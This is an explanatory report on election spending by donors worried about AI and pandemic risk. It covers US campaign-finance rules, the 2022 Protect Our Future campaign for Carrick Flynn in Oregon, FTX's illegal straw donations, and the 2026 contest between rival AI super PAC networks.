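# Election spending by donors worried about AI and catastrophic risk

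## Who the donors are and what election law lets them do

Since 2022, a small number of wealthy donors have spent heavily on elections to the US Congress because they fear catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that an event kills a large share of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The events they fear most are an engineered pandemic and a loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They described their first large round of spending, in 2022, as support for pandemic prevention. By the midterm elections of November 2026, their focus was AI and they faced organised opposition. A network of groups called Public First spent money to support candidates who want binding AI safety rules. A rival network, Leading the Future, spent money to support candidates who want few rules, or a single national law in place of many state ones.

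Many of the donors worried about AI and catastrophic risk came to these concerns through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of using money and time that do the most good. Its early members mostly gave to charities for the world's poor. Much of the movement later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future, for instance by preventing human extinction, is a leading moral priority. Two fortunes paid for much of the movement's growth. One belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. The other belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was the movement's best-known donor until FTX collapsed in November 2022.

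### Why they turned to elections

Congress can set the federal budget for pandemic preparedness and require companies to test AI models before release. A private foundation can do neither, though it can pay for vaccine research or for studies of how AI systems fail. Few of the 535 members of Congress specialise in pandemic preparedness or AI, so one well-informed new member might have a lot of influence.

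The price also looked low. The blog Slate Star Codex, which many effective altruists read, had argued that Americans spend surprisingly little on politics, and that Elon Musk alone could have paid for both sides of a two-year election cycle.

Donors making a gift of this kind rely on an expected-value calculation. They multiply the value of an outcome by the change in its probability and compare the result with the cost. In an invented example, a donor puts $10 million into a House race and expects the money to raise a candidate's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. If elected, the candidate would have a 1% chance of getting a pandemic-defence programme through a Congress that would otherwise ignore it, and the programme would be worth $100 billion in deaths and losses avoided. Electing the candidate is therefore worth 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Raising the chance of that by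 5 percentage points gives an expected benefit of $50 million for the $10 million gift.

That looks like a bargain, but the estimate depends on guesses. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Low guess | High guess | Expected benefit of the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Rise in the chance of winning | 1 point | 10 points | $10 million to $100 million |
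| Chance that the member gets the programme passed | 0.01% | 5% | $0.5 million to $250 million |
| Worth of the programme | $10 billion | $1,000 billion | $5 million to $500 million |

The donor knows the cost to the dollar. The effect on the race is uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten, but researchers can study it because elections are frequent and have results. The value of the seat combines the last two rows and ranges from $1 million to $50 billion. With a 5-point effect, the gift breaks even only if the seat is worth at least $200 million, and nobody can observe whether a real seat is worth that much. A longtermist who counts future generations has no obvious ceiling for the last row, so almost any race passes the test, which makes it a poor guide to which races to fund. The gift's expected value can also be negative if the new member backs a harmful rule, or if voters and colleagues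 come to resent the cause because of the money behind it.

Donors close to effective altruism were thinking about the returns on their political spending before any of it concerned AI. Political Wire (2020), quoting the news site Recode, described tech billionaires who had spent years studying how to get the most from each additional political dollar. Moskovitz's biggest public bet that autumn was based on evidence that television advertising works best just before the vote. Yet when Moskovitz and Tuna announced a $20 million gift in 2016, they wrote, "We have reservations about anyone using large amounts of money to influence elections," in a post quoted by International Business Times.

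### From the donor to the advertisement

Federal law does not let a donor give $10 million to a candidate or to an ordinary political action committee (PAC), which pools gifts and passes them on to candidates. For 2025 and 2026, one person may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election. Primary and general elections count separately, so the total is $7,000 per candidate, according to the law blog Inside Political Law (2025). Corporations may not give to candidates at all. An ordinary PAC may accept only $5,000 a year from each person, according to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers these rules.

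Two court rulings in early 2010 gave donors another way to spend money on elections. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, a nonprofit corporation wanted to offer a hostile film about Hillary Clinton on cable television shortly before the 2008 primaries. On 21 January 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent expenditures by corporations, meaning spending that openly supports or opposes a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. According to the FEC's account of the case, the Court held that a gift to a candidate may be part of a corrupt bargain but independent spending does not give rise to corruption, so the government had no good reason to ban it.

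On 26 March, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down the $5,000 limit on gifts to groups that only spend independently. The judges reasoned that if independent spending does not corrupt, neither does giving to a group that does nothing else. The trial court, according to the FEC's summary, had expected nominally independent groups to become "conduits for corruption" and rich donors to hide behind "dubious and misleading names".

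These rulings led to the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The donor in the invented example can therefore give $7,000 to the candidate and the other $9,993,000 to a super PAC that supports that candidate.

A good deal then hangs on the word "coordinate". Under the test in the FEC's *Coordinated communications*, an advertisement is coordinated only if it meets three conditions at once:

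- Somebody other than the campaign pays for it.
- Its content is electoral, for example because it urges a vote, or because it names a House candidate in the district within 90 days of the election.
- The payer and the campaign have dealt with each other in one of several listed ways. The candidate may have asked for the advertisement, or helped to choose its audience or timing. Or the payer may have hired a consultant who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days and who passes on its plans.

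A super PAC may not make gifts to a candidate, and a coordinated advertisement counts as one. But the exceptions are broad. Most of the conduct rules for coordination do not apply to information from public sources, including a candidate's own website. A campaign can therefore post the message it wants voters to hear, and a super PAC can write its advertisements around that message without contacting the campaign. One consulting firm may even serve both if a written policy bars the two teams from sharing what they know.

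On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The caps on contributions to parties still stand, as the law firm Akin Gump notes in *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*. An individual can give a national party committee only $44,300 a year for general use, so a donor with millions to spend on one race still goes to a super PAC.

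### When the names come out

Both 2010 rulings left disclosure requirements in place, and super PACs must tell the FEC who funds them. But they report their spending much sooner than they name their donors. Once a committee has spent $10,000 on independent expenditures in a race, it must report the spending to the FEC within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before the vote, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours.

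Voters can learn within a day that a group has bought $1 million of advertising against a candidate, but the group names its donors only in its regular reports, which may come after the vote. For a primary on 23 June 2026, a super PAC on the quarterly schedule owes a report by 11 June, 12 days before the vote, but that report covers only money received by 3 June. A donor who gives on 4 June appears in the next quarterly report, due 15 July. A committee on the monthly schedule files no special report before a primary and reports all its June gifts on 20 July, almost four weeks after the vote.

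Some super PACs, known as "pop-ups," plan around this calendar by registering a few weeks before a primary, so that their first list of donors isn't due until after it. IBTimes UK's *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs* describes the tactic. One pop-up, Lead Left PAC, reported more than $2.4 million of advertising in Democratic primaries in 2026. Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules on political money, accused Lead Left of illegally hiding its suppliers. But it conceded in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* that current law does not prohibit timing registration to delay donor reports.

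A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can do some election work without ever publishing its donors' names, and its election money is often called dark money. If a donor gives to the nonprofit and the nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit. Public First Action, at the centre of the Public First network, is a 501(c)(4), according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Leading the Future is a super PAC, so its donors appear in FEC records. The Public First side wants AI companies to be more open, but its structure is less open than Leading the Future's. However, its largest known donor, the AI company Anthropic, announced its support publicly.

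These rules have barely been enforced. The FEC needs four commissioners to approve a penalty or give formal advice. It has had fewer since the spring of 2025, months before Leading the Future existed, and now has two. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reports a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit after which the claims expire. A Senate committee sent two nominees to the full Senate on 1 December 2026. The law has remained in force throughout. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that the FEC can enforce it once it has a quorum again, and that the Justice Department can prosecute crimes in the meantime.

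### Why the money goes to primaries

In most House districts, one party is so dominant that its nominee is almost certain to win in November. The party's primary, in which voters choose the nominee months earlier, effectively decides who wins the seat. If the sitting member is retiring, the seat is open and no candidate has the advantages of incumbency.

A safe, open seat suits an outside donor. Few people vote in primaries, so persuading a modest number of voters can change the result. The candidates all belong to the same party, so voters can't use party labels to choose between them, and most are little known, so advertising has more influence. In most states the leader wins even without a majority. Carrick Flynn, a researcher on AI policy and pandemics backed by Bankman-Fried's money, lost a 2022 Oregon primary to a rival who received 26,101 votes, according to a count on the EA Forum,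 effective altruism's main discussion site. In the New York primary of June 2026, where AI groups on both sides spent millions, the winner received 39% of the vote, Fortune (2026) reported.

A single-issue donor has another reason to spend in primaries. Candidates in the same primary tend to agree about most things, so the donor can try to elect someone with different views on AI without changing which party holds the seat. But the donor may also gain less from winning, because in the calculation above a seat is worth only the difference between the favoured candidate and whoever would win otherwise, and in a primary that other person may want much the same AI rules.

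### Timeline

- **September 2016:** Moskovitz and Tuna pledge $20 million to help elect Hillary Clinton and other Democrats. HuffPost reports that $5 million goes to each of two super PACs. The aim is to defeat Donald Trump; AI plays no part.
- **Autumn 2020:** Moskovitz gives at least $22 million to Future Forward, a super PAC for Joe Biden, according to Fox Business' *Facebook co-founder helps bankroll Silicon Valley anti-Trump ad blitz*. Bankman-Fried is another of its donors.
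- **May 2022:** Flynn loses in Oregon.
- **November 2022:** FTX goes bankrupt.
- **August 2025:** Leading the Future launches with $100 million. Its model, The Argument explains, is Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used against its critics in Congress.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic announces a gift to Public First Action.
- **June 2026:** Alex Bores, a state legislator whom the pro-regulation groups support and Leading the Future opposes, loses the New York primary.
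- **3 November 2026:** Midterm elections. Democrats win the Senate majority.

People with money in AI companies are funding both sides of the 2026 contest. According to Koltai's reading of the FEC filings, Leading the Future has received $125 million from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, his wife Anna Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First Action has received $40 million from Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the two sides' combined total at more than $180 million and treats them as one industry buying influence over its own regulation.

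## The 2022 campaigns funded by Sam Bankman-Fried

Before Sam Bankman-Fried spent heavily on House races, he and his younger brother Gabe tried lobbying. Gabe, a former trader, was a junior aide to a Democratic congressman when he founded Guarding Against Pandemics, a nonprofit that pressed Congress to fund pandemic prevention. It was not legally required to name its donors, but it disclosed that Sam was a major one. Its supporters gave their reasons in *Guarding Against Pandemics*, a fundraising post from the autumn of 2021: government budgets were large, hardly anybody was lobbying for biosecurity, and COVID-19 had made the public receptive, though probably not for long.

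The group asked Congress for $30 billion towards the Biden administration's $65 billion preparedness plan, to be included in the large budget bill that Democrats were writing in 2021. It ran advertisements in the home states of Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, two Democratic senators whose votes the bill needed. According to InfluenceWatch's *Gabe Bankman-Fried*, the group hired 26 lobbyists and spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2022. The bill never included anything close to $30 billion for the plan, and Manchin then blocked the whole bill. The American Prospect, which interviewed Gabe, had pointed out that pandemic prevention had no organised voters behind it, so it was among the first things cut when a bill had to shrink.

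Sam held a similar view, telling Theodore Schleifer of the news site Puck that no lobby was fighting against preparedness but "the default for everything is inaction". According to Schleifer's story, which Election Law Blog excerpted, the brothers' new plan was to fund a proposed California ballot initiative on pandemic prevention and to elect a few members of Congress who would put pandemics ahead of every other issue. Their lobbying group put $12 million into the initiative, and Moskovitz added $9.5 million. Sam started a super PAC, Protect Our Future, to help elect the candidates.

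### How Protect Our Future worked

The PAC started in January 2022. Its president was Michael Sadowsky, a Democratic data scientist who had been a strategist for the lobbying group Guarding Against Pandemics. That group endorsed candidates, and the PAC considered those endorsements when deciding where its money would most help them win. Legally, it was a hybrid PAC, which may also give directly to candidates from a separate account, but by July it had made no such contributions. All its election spending went to Democratic House primaries.

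According to FactCheck.org's profile *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022), the PAC had raised $28 million by 30 June, including $23 million from Bankman-Fried and $1 million from Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. Bankman-Fried gave $9 million in February, $4 million in March and $10 million in April. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported the April gift on 21 May, four days after the primary that mattered most to the PAC. By the end of the year, prosecutors had charged him with fraud and campaign finance violations, and NBC News' *Here are the races where Bankman-Fried's donations mattered most* put his share at $27 million out of $28.5 million.

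### The candidate in Oregon

Almost half of the PAC's election spending went into one race, for the sixth House seat Oregon gained after the 2020 census. The new district ran from Portland's south-western suburbs past Salem, the state capital. The seat was open and safely Democratic, which suits an outside donor. Biden would have carried the district by 13 points in 2020, and nine Democrats were running.

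Carrick Flynn, who was 35, had grown up poor in the Oregon town of Vernonia and was homeless for a time after a flood destroyed his family's house. He attended the University of Oregon on a scholarship and then Yale Law School. He spent years studying advanced AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group he had helped found, and later worked as a researcher at Georgetown University. He had also worked on pandemics since 2015. VanderHart (2022) reported in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?* that Flynn helped write a policy that became part of a White House pandemic proposal. Congress dropped the plan from its 2021 infrastructure bill, and Flynn cited that as a key reason for running.

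Flynn had moved back to Oregon in 2020 and had voted there in only two elections since turning 18. He and Bankman-Fried both said little about why the PAC had picked him, and Flynn said he had never spoken to Bankman-Fried. But they belonged to the same small circle. Flynn's wife had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism in the same period as Bankman-Fried, and Sadowsky gave his own money to Flynn's campaign.

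Other effective altruists gave too. In February Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Flynn's former boss at Oxford, published an appeal titled "The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)". The $5,800 was the legal maximum for the primary and general elections together. Snyder-Beattie awarded biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Moskovitz helped to fund. He wrote that a gift was worth making if Flynn's victory would do more good than $50 million of donations. That is the break-even point only if each $1 million of direct gifts raised Flynn's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points. Flynn's campaign raised $1,147,786, according to ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon*, most of it from outside Oregon.

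### Twelve weeks of advertising

The PAC reported its first spending on Flynn on 22 February, twelve weeks before the vote: $540,600 for television, $815,976 for digital advertising and a small amount for production. By late April its spending for Flynn exceeded what all the other Democrats in the race had raised or lent themselves. By the end of the race it had spent $5.8 million on pro-Flynn television, $2.7 million on digital advertising, $0.9 million on mail and smaller sums on radio, phone calls and yard signs, according to the filings in ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*. No outside group had ever spent so much on a single House primary.

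The advertisements presented Flynn mainly as a friend to seniors, a protector of the vulnerable and a creator of jobs. His website listed pandemic preparedness below jobs and health care.

In a complaint to the FEC dated 1 March, the campaign of Matt West, an Intel engineer running for the same nomination, alleged that the PAC had coordinated with Flynn's campaign. The PAC had sent its advertisement to television stations on 17 February, the same day that Flynn's campaign put a video with some of the same footage on YouTube. West's campaign manager concluded that the PAC must have received the footage privately. Flynn's campaign answered that it had published a shorter video with the relevant shots on 4 February. It had later made that video private, but it gave reporters viewing data showing that the public could see it at the time. Sadowsky called the charge "absurd and inaccurate", according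 to Willamette Week's *Congressional Campaign Alleges Super PAC and Democratic Candidate for Oregon’s New Seat* (2022).

If the earlier video was public, the PAC was free to use it. The complaint did not slow spending by the PAC, which put another $10 million into the race after its first purchases.

### Two more committees with the same donor

On 11 April, news broke that House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to Speaker Nancy Pelosi, had bought about $1 million of television advertising for Flynn. The group exists to help Democrats beat Republicans and had taken sides in a Democratic primary only a few times. Six of Flynn's rivals condemned the decision in a joint statement and then held a press conference in Salem. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon called the group's decision "flat-out wrong".

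Some of the anger was about race. More than a fifth of the district's residents were Latino, and three of Flynn's opponents were women of color with experience in public office. BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, spent nearly $1 million supporting one of them, the state legislator Andrea Salinas. Loretta Smith, a former county commissioner, accused the party's leaders of taking Black women for granted.

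House Majority PAC said it backed Flynn because he would help Democrats hold the House. This was hard to believe, given that the seat leaned Democratic by 13 points. Salinas hinted to HuffPost that Bankman-Fried might be paying for the advertisements, and on 20 April a filing showed that he had given House Majority PAC $6 million. He had helped fund the group whose support made Flynn look like the party's choice. The filing doesn't prove that he gave the money in exchange for that support, since a large Democratic donor might have made the same gift without a deal.

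A third committee, Justice Unites Us, spent $846,000 on Flynn in April. It described its mission as supporting Asian American and Pacific Islander voters and candidates, but the only candidate it had supported was Flynn, who is white. Because it began spending in April, it did not have to name its donors until 20 May, three days after the primary. Its report then listed Protect Our Care, a health care group that knew of no such gift. After reporters asked questions, Justice Unites Us blamed a typo and filed a correction naming Protect Our Future as its only donor. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* reported this a week after Flynn lost. Bankman-Fried's money had gone to all three committees supporting Flynn, which had looked to voters like separate groups.

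### The last week and the result

In early May, a draft Supreme Court decision ending the constitutional right to abortion leaked. Salinas was already running an ad about abortion rights. Protect Our Future responded with an ad about Flynn's late mother, who had been forced into a care home when she became pregnant and had been abused there. Local reporters found the ad confusing.

Starting on 11 May, the PAC spent $935,705 against Salinas in four days, more than half of it on television. Oregon votes by mail, so some voters had already returned their ballots. The PAC did not spend against any other Democrat that year.

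A week before the vote, Salinas described her own polling, which put her 4 points ahead, as "a statistical dead heat". She won with 26,101 votes to Flynn's 13,052. She then won the seat in November, so the PAC had spent nearly $1 million attacking a future member of Congress whose support it might have wanted for pandemic funding.

| Spending to elect Flynn | Amount |
|---|---|
| Protect Our Future, supporting Flynn | $10.45 million |
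| Protect Our Future, opposing Salinas | $0.94 million |
| House Majority PAC | $0.94 million |
| Justice Unites Us | $0.85 million |
| Flynn's own campaign | $1.15 million |
| **Total** | **$14.3 million** |

The best-known figure from the race is $1,217 spent per vote. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* reported it within days of the election, while officials were still counting votes. Dividing the article's $14 million total by the final vote count gives about $1,070 per vote, and using the fuller total in the table gives just under $1,100. The article compared its figure with about $101 per vote for Salinas and her backers, also based on the early count, and just over $500 per vote for Michael Bloomberg's 2020 presidential campaign.

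Cost per vote is a crude measure because it treats every vote as one the money bought, when some people would have chosen Flynn anyway. It also leaves out that the money lifted a man almost nobody in the district knew to second place out of nine. A campaign that spent as much and won the seat would have looked extravagant too.

### How Oregon received the money

Flynn's opponents made the money the main issue in the race. "If Carrick Flynn wins this race, democracy is dead," said Cody Reynolds, who had put $2.7 million into his own campaign. Kathleen Harder, a physician, complained that the money behind Flynn was crowding out discussion of abortion. Richard Clucas, a political scientist at Portland State University, told NPR that "one has to wonder what's going on" when so much outside money reaches a newcomer, according to Michigan Public's *Bitter feuds and crypto ties*. Flynn laughed about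 a tweet that cast him as the Manchurian Candidate, the brainwashed politician in the film, and said he would hang it on his wall.

His own remarks made things worse. He played down protections for the spotted owl, the subject of an old and bitter dispute in Oregon's timber country, and expressed sympathy for Timber Unity, a group that had helped to block state climate legislation. Several environmental organisations jointly rebuked him, and his spokesman said he had misspoken. He had also never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city.

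A Democratic organiser in the district, whose group had co-sponsored a candidates' forum, told Flynn's supporters afterwards that he had remained an enigma. People still asked the organiser what Flynn had done, even though his advertisements often ran three times in an hour of television. By the organiser's count, fewer than ten Oregonians outside Flynn's family had given to his campaign, while Salinas had received more than 750 contributions from within the state. The organiser thought donors who wanted pandemic preparedness would have done better to approach Salinas.

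### The lessons supporters drew

The lesson that came up most often was that local ties matter. One effective altruist who had given Flynn the legal maximum argued that Flynn would probably have won if he had held local office first. As far as this supporter could tell, Flynn was the only candidate who had grown up in Oregon, but he came across as the outsider because he had moved back so recently. Despite Flynn's two-to-one defeat, the same supporter guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to their communities and learned to talk like politicians.

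Trevor Klee, a businessman sympathetic to the movement, blamed the strategy as well as the candidate. He argued that voters don't choose a representative based on pandemic prevention, so Flynn should have campaigned on what Democrats in the district cared about and worked on pandemics once elected. Klee also suspected that the money had gone into blanket advertising without anyone testing which messages worked, and he thought campaigns should save their advertising for the end.

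Some of this doesn't fit the record. The PAC's advertisements did talk mostly about jobs and seniors, and it bought 58% of its pro-Flynn television in the last four weeks. Klee was guessing about testing, since he hadn't seen inside the campaign, and the PAC's president was a professional pollster. His complaint about saturation holds up better. By May few voters can have needed another advertisement to learn Flynn's name, but they lacked a reason to trust him.

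Cryptocurrency contributed to that distrust. Bankman-Fried owned an exchange, Congress was considering how to regulate the industry, and Salinas told reporters that "one could make a connection there". Flynn's website didn't mention crypto. David Shor, a Democratic pollster who had known Bankman-Fried's circle before they were rich, said they were "genuinely obsessed with preventing pandemics", but few voters could check this.

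The supporter who had stressed local ties noted that effective altruism itself did Flynn little harm. He was a vegan who had written about superintelligent AI, but his opponents hardly used any of that because they could attack his backing from a crypto billionaire instead. The supporter also doubted that the size of the spending mattered, because other candidates had taken $1 million or $2 million from the same PAC, faced the same attacks and won. That underrates how unusual the Oregon race was, since record spending on an unknown candidate was news in itself, and local reporters covered it for three months.

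Late in the race, some effective altruists cited a betting market that gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50% chance each. They took this to mean that the result would be close and that a few more gifts could decide it. But even odds can also mean that bettors have little to go on, in which case the result could still be lopsided. An extra $5,800 can tip a close race but makes no difference in a lopsided one.

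### The other seventeen candidates

Protect Our Future endorsed 27 candidates and bought advertising or mail for 18 of them. Excluding Flynn, it spent an average of about $756,000 per candidate on those purchases. Fifteen of the 18 won their primaries and 13 entered Congress.

| Result | Candidates | Spent on their races |
|---|---|---|
| Lost the primary | Carrick Flynn (Oregon), Adam Hollier (Michigan), Josh Lafazan (New York) | $13.2 million |
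| Won the primary, lost in November | Francis Conole and Laura Gillen (both New York) | $0.8 million |
| Elected to the House | Shontel Brown (Ohio), Nikki Budzinski, Jesús García and Jonathan Jackson (Illinois), Jasmine Crockett (Texas), Valerie Foushee (North Carolina), Maxwell Frost and Jared Moskowitz (Florida), Robert Garcia and Sydney Kamlager (California), Lucy McBath (Georgia), Morgan McGarvey (Kentucky), Robert Menendez (New Jersey) | $10.3 million |

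Counted by candidates, the PAC won 83% of its primaries. Counted by dollars, it put 54% of its money into the three it lost.

The wins are also less impressive than they look, because several of the candidates were likely to win anyway. Brown and García already sat in the House, and Brown's main opponent was Nina Turner, whom she had beaten in 2021. Menendez was the son of a New Jersey senator. Crockett received about $993,000 of support before the first round of her primary. This may have helped her lead that round easily, but the PAC then spent another $452,000 on a runoff in which she was already the front-runner. At least four of the 15 winners were therefore strong favourites, and there may be more under a stricter count of the open seats. McBath faced a real contest because redistricting had set her against another sitting member, Carolyn Bourdeaux, and the PAC spent $1.9 million to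 help her win. Political scientists have studied whether such spending changes results, using better evidence than one PAC's list of winners.

After FTX collapsed, a critic within effective altruism reviewed the PAC's endorsements in *Protect Our Future's Crypto Politics*. One of the critic's two charges was that the PAC had favoured incumbents and likely winners in safe seats. The PAC did favour safe seats, because primaries mattered most there, but only three of the 18 candidates it spent money on were sitting members. The critic argued that it should instead have helped Democrats beat Republicans in November, since Republicans were less likely to pass Biden's pandemic plan. Bankman-Fried did some of that through his $6 million gift to House Majority PAC.

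The second charge was that 16 of the 27 endorsed candidates had shown sympathy for cryptocurrency or held committee seats that mattered to the industry. The PAC spent nearly $1 million on Frost, for example, almost all of it after he announced a crypto advisory council for his campaign. The count is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because some of the links were tenuous. The critic agreed to correct a claim about committee seats after a reader checked it. Another reader asked how many members of Congress in general would meet the same standard, and nobody had worked that out. Politicians hostile to crypto may also have turned down Bankman-Fried's help. The strongest evidence is the overlap with Web3 Forward, a PAC that openly promoted the industry. Protect Our Future endorsed eight of the 14 candidates that Web3 Forward spent money on.

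Even if the only motive was preventing pandemics, the PAC had set out to find candidates who would put that issue above everything else, and Schleifer reported that no candidate fitted that description better than Flynn.

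## FTX's illegal donations and the return of the money

The money that Protect Our Future spent on Flynn and the other candidates came from FTX's customers, who had not agreed to give it. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, three days after the midterm elections, with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. Bankman-Fried had taken the money and spent some of it on politics, partly in his own name and partly in the names of two colleagues. The colleagues were straw donors, who give somebody else's money in their own names, which is illegal in US federal elections.

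### How customers' deposits became political gifts

Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, was the public face of its giving to the left. Ryan Salame, who ran FTX's subsidiary in the Bahamas, gave to Republicans. Prosecutors described both men without naming them in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2023), filed that February. Schwartz (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX straw donors made tens of millions of dollars*, used election records to work out who they probably were. Prosecutors named them in September 2023 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Information*, which set out the charges against Salame.

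According to these documents and the evidence at Bankman-Fried's trial, the money moved in four steps:

1. Customers who wanted to deposit dollars with FTX wired them to bank accounts belonging to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, or to North Dimension, a shell company he had set up because a bank would not open an account for FTX.
2. Alameda wired money to Singh's or Salame's personal bank account. Staff recorded the payments as "loans" or "expenses", but most had no written agreement, and nobody set an interest rate or repaid anything.
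3. The money soon went on to a campaign or political committee. Singh testified that Salame sent gifts from Singh's account as though Singh were making them.
4. The campaign or committee reported Singh or Salame to the FEC as the donor.

From March 2022 the group arranged gifts in a chat called "Donation Processing" on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with messages set to delete automatically. Shortly before the midterms, an employee had instructions to wire $107,000 from Bankman-Fried to the New York State Democratic Committee, but Bankman-Fried then asked the employee to put the gift in the name of one of the straw donors. Singh was the only person who gave the committee that amount, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sam Bankman-Fried prosecutors allege plot to shape crypto policy*.

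Others chose some of the gifts made in Singh's name. A political consultant working for Bankman-Fried asked him to give at least $1 million to a super PAC associated with gay rights, telling him that as "the center left face of our spending" he would have to make many such gifts "for transactional purposes". Singh was uncomfortable but went ahead. Election records show a $1.1 million gift from him to the LGBTQ Victory Fund Federal PAC in July 2022.

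Donating in other people's names let Bankman-Fried support Republicans without Democrats finding out and give more than the legal limit. With two straw donors, he could give a candidate $17,400 instead of $5,800. Prosecutors found dozens of cases in which he had already given to a candidate and used a straw donor to get around the limit. Donations to candidates from Alameda's money also broke the ban on corporate gifts.

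In November 2022, as FTX ran out of cash, Singh wrote to Bankman-Fried that "maybe 80m" had gone through his bank account in his name. He suggested a backdated sale of cryptocurrency to cancel his apparent debt to Alameda, but FTX collapsed before they could do it. Schwartz described the $80 million as donations, but Singh's message also mentioned personal spending, and his reported political gifts came to about a tenth of that sum.

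### How much there was

There are several totals for FTX's political money, and they count different things. Roll Call's *Bankman-Fried used customer funds for campaign largesse, charges say* added up what the three men had reported giving. FTX's new managers, who ran the bankrupt estate on behalf of its creditors, looked at a longer period. Prosecutors used a figure of more than $100 million in a new indictment in August 2023, according to Blockworks' *New indictment alleges Sam Bankman-Fried gave more than $100M to politicians*. That figure came from an internal Alameda spreadsheet of political contributions, although the FEC's records don't list Alameda as a donor for the 2022 midterms.

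| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $71.9 million | Gifts reported for 2021 and 2022: Bankman-Fried $39.9 million, Salame $23.7 million, Singh $8.3 million |
| $93 million | Gifts from FTX and its executives between March 2020 and November 2022, according to the estate |
| More than $100 million | Political gifts that Alameda paid for, according to prosecutors |
| "Tens of millions" | More than 300 contributions that broke election law, according to prosecutors |

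Prosecutors were inconsistent about how much of this was illegal under election law. In *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) on Bankman-Fried, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York first called the whole $100 million unlawful, but in its detailed account it put the unlawful donations at tens of millions. The smaller figure makes more sense, because a company may legally give unlimited sums to a super PAC if it gives in its own name.

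Some of the gap between the reported $71.9 million and the $100 million may be gifts to state politicians, which the FEC does not track, or to nonprofits that keep their donors secret. Bankman-Fried said after the collapse that he had given as much to Republicans as to Democrats, but that the Republican share went through dark money. FEC records could not confirm or refute that.

By Roll Call's count, more than 40% of the members of Congress who took office in January 2023 had received support from FTX executives and staff, directly or through super PACs.

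### What the money was for

Prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried wanted to raise his standing in Washington and FTX's profile, and to win over candidates who could help pass laws that suited him. They emphasized cryptocurrency regulation most. In a private message, Salame wrote that the plan was "to weed out anti crypto dems for pro crypto dems" and to do the same among Republicans. He told the same person that Bankman-Fried had to hide some gifts because politicians in each party would not talk to anyone who gave to the other.

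The FTX executives' choice of recipients suggests that they cared more about access than about who won. In the 2022 Senate races in Nevada, Ohio and Pennsylvania, they gave to both the Democrat and the Republican. Salame acknowledged that his donations had got him meetings with House and Senate leaders.

It is still unclear how much of the money was meant for pandemic prevention. The gifts can't be cleanly divided into open gifts for pandemic prevention, gifts for crypto policy and concealed gifts, because the concealed gifts also had purposes and so the groups overlap. There is good evidence of whose name was on a gift and which bank accounts it passed through, but much less of why Bankman-Fried wanted any particular gift made.

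The clearest examples of gifts for pandemic prevention are Bankman-Fried's donations to Protect Our Future and to his brother's group, Guarding Against Pandemics. He did not keep these gifts secret. Those to Protect Our Future also seem to fall outside the election-law offences that prosecutors described, since he made them in his own name to a super PAC. But prosecutors wrote in their sentencing memorandum, in a passage that HackerNoon reprinted, that gifts to Guarding Against Pandemics came from FTX customers' funds. If Alameda supplied the money for Singh's $1 million gift to Protect Our Future, that gift was a straw donation, which concealed the source of the money.

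The evidence that donations were meant to influence crypto policy is strongest for Salame's gifts to Republicans, because he explained their purpose in writing. The same office's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) on Salame contrasts him, as someone who wanted money and influence, with colleagues who "purported to follow the philosophy of effective altruism". The real donor in these gifts, Alameda, was concealed too.

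Singh's gifts to the left are the hardest to classify. Prosecutors said the gifts served Bankman-Fried's agenda, and in the Salame memorandum they mentioned "other causes favored by Bankman-Fried" alongside crypto. Those causes could include pandemic prevention, but prosecutors did not list them and did not need to, because a straw donation is illegal whatever its purpose.

Tracing money through bank accounts doesn't reveal its purpose and is limited even as proof of its source. Paige Owens, an FBI forensic accountant, showed the jury charts of transfers from Alameda to political recipients. According to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Paige Owens*, the defence pointed out that the government had selected the transactions and that her analysis could not identify where the incoming money had originated.

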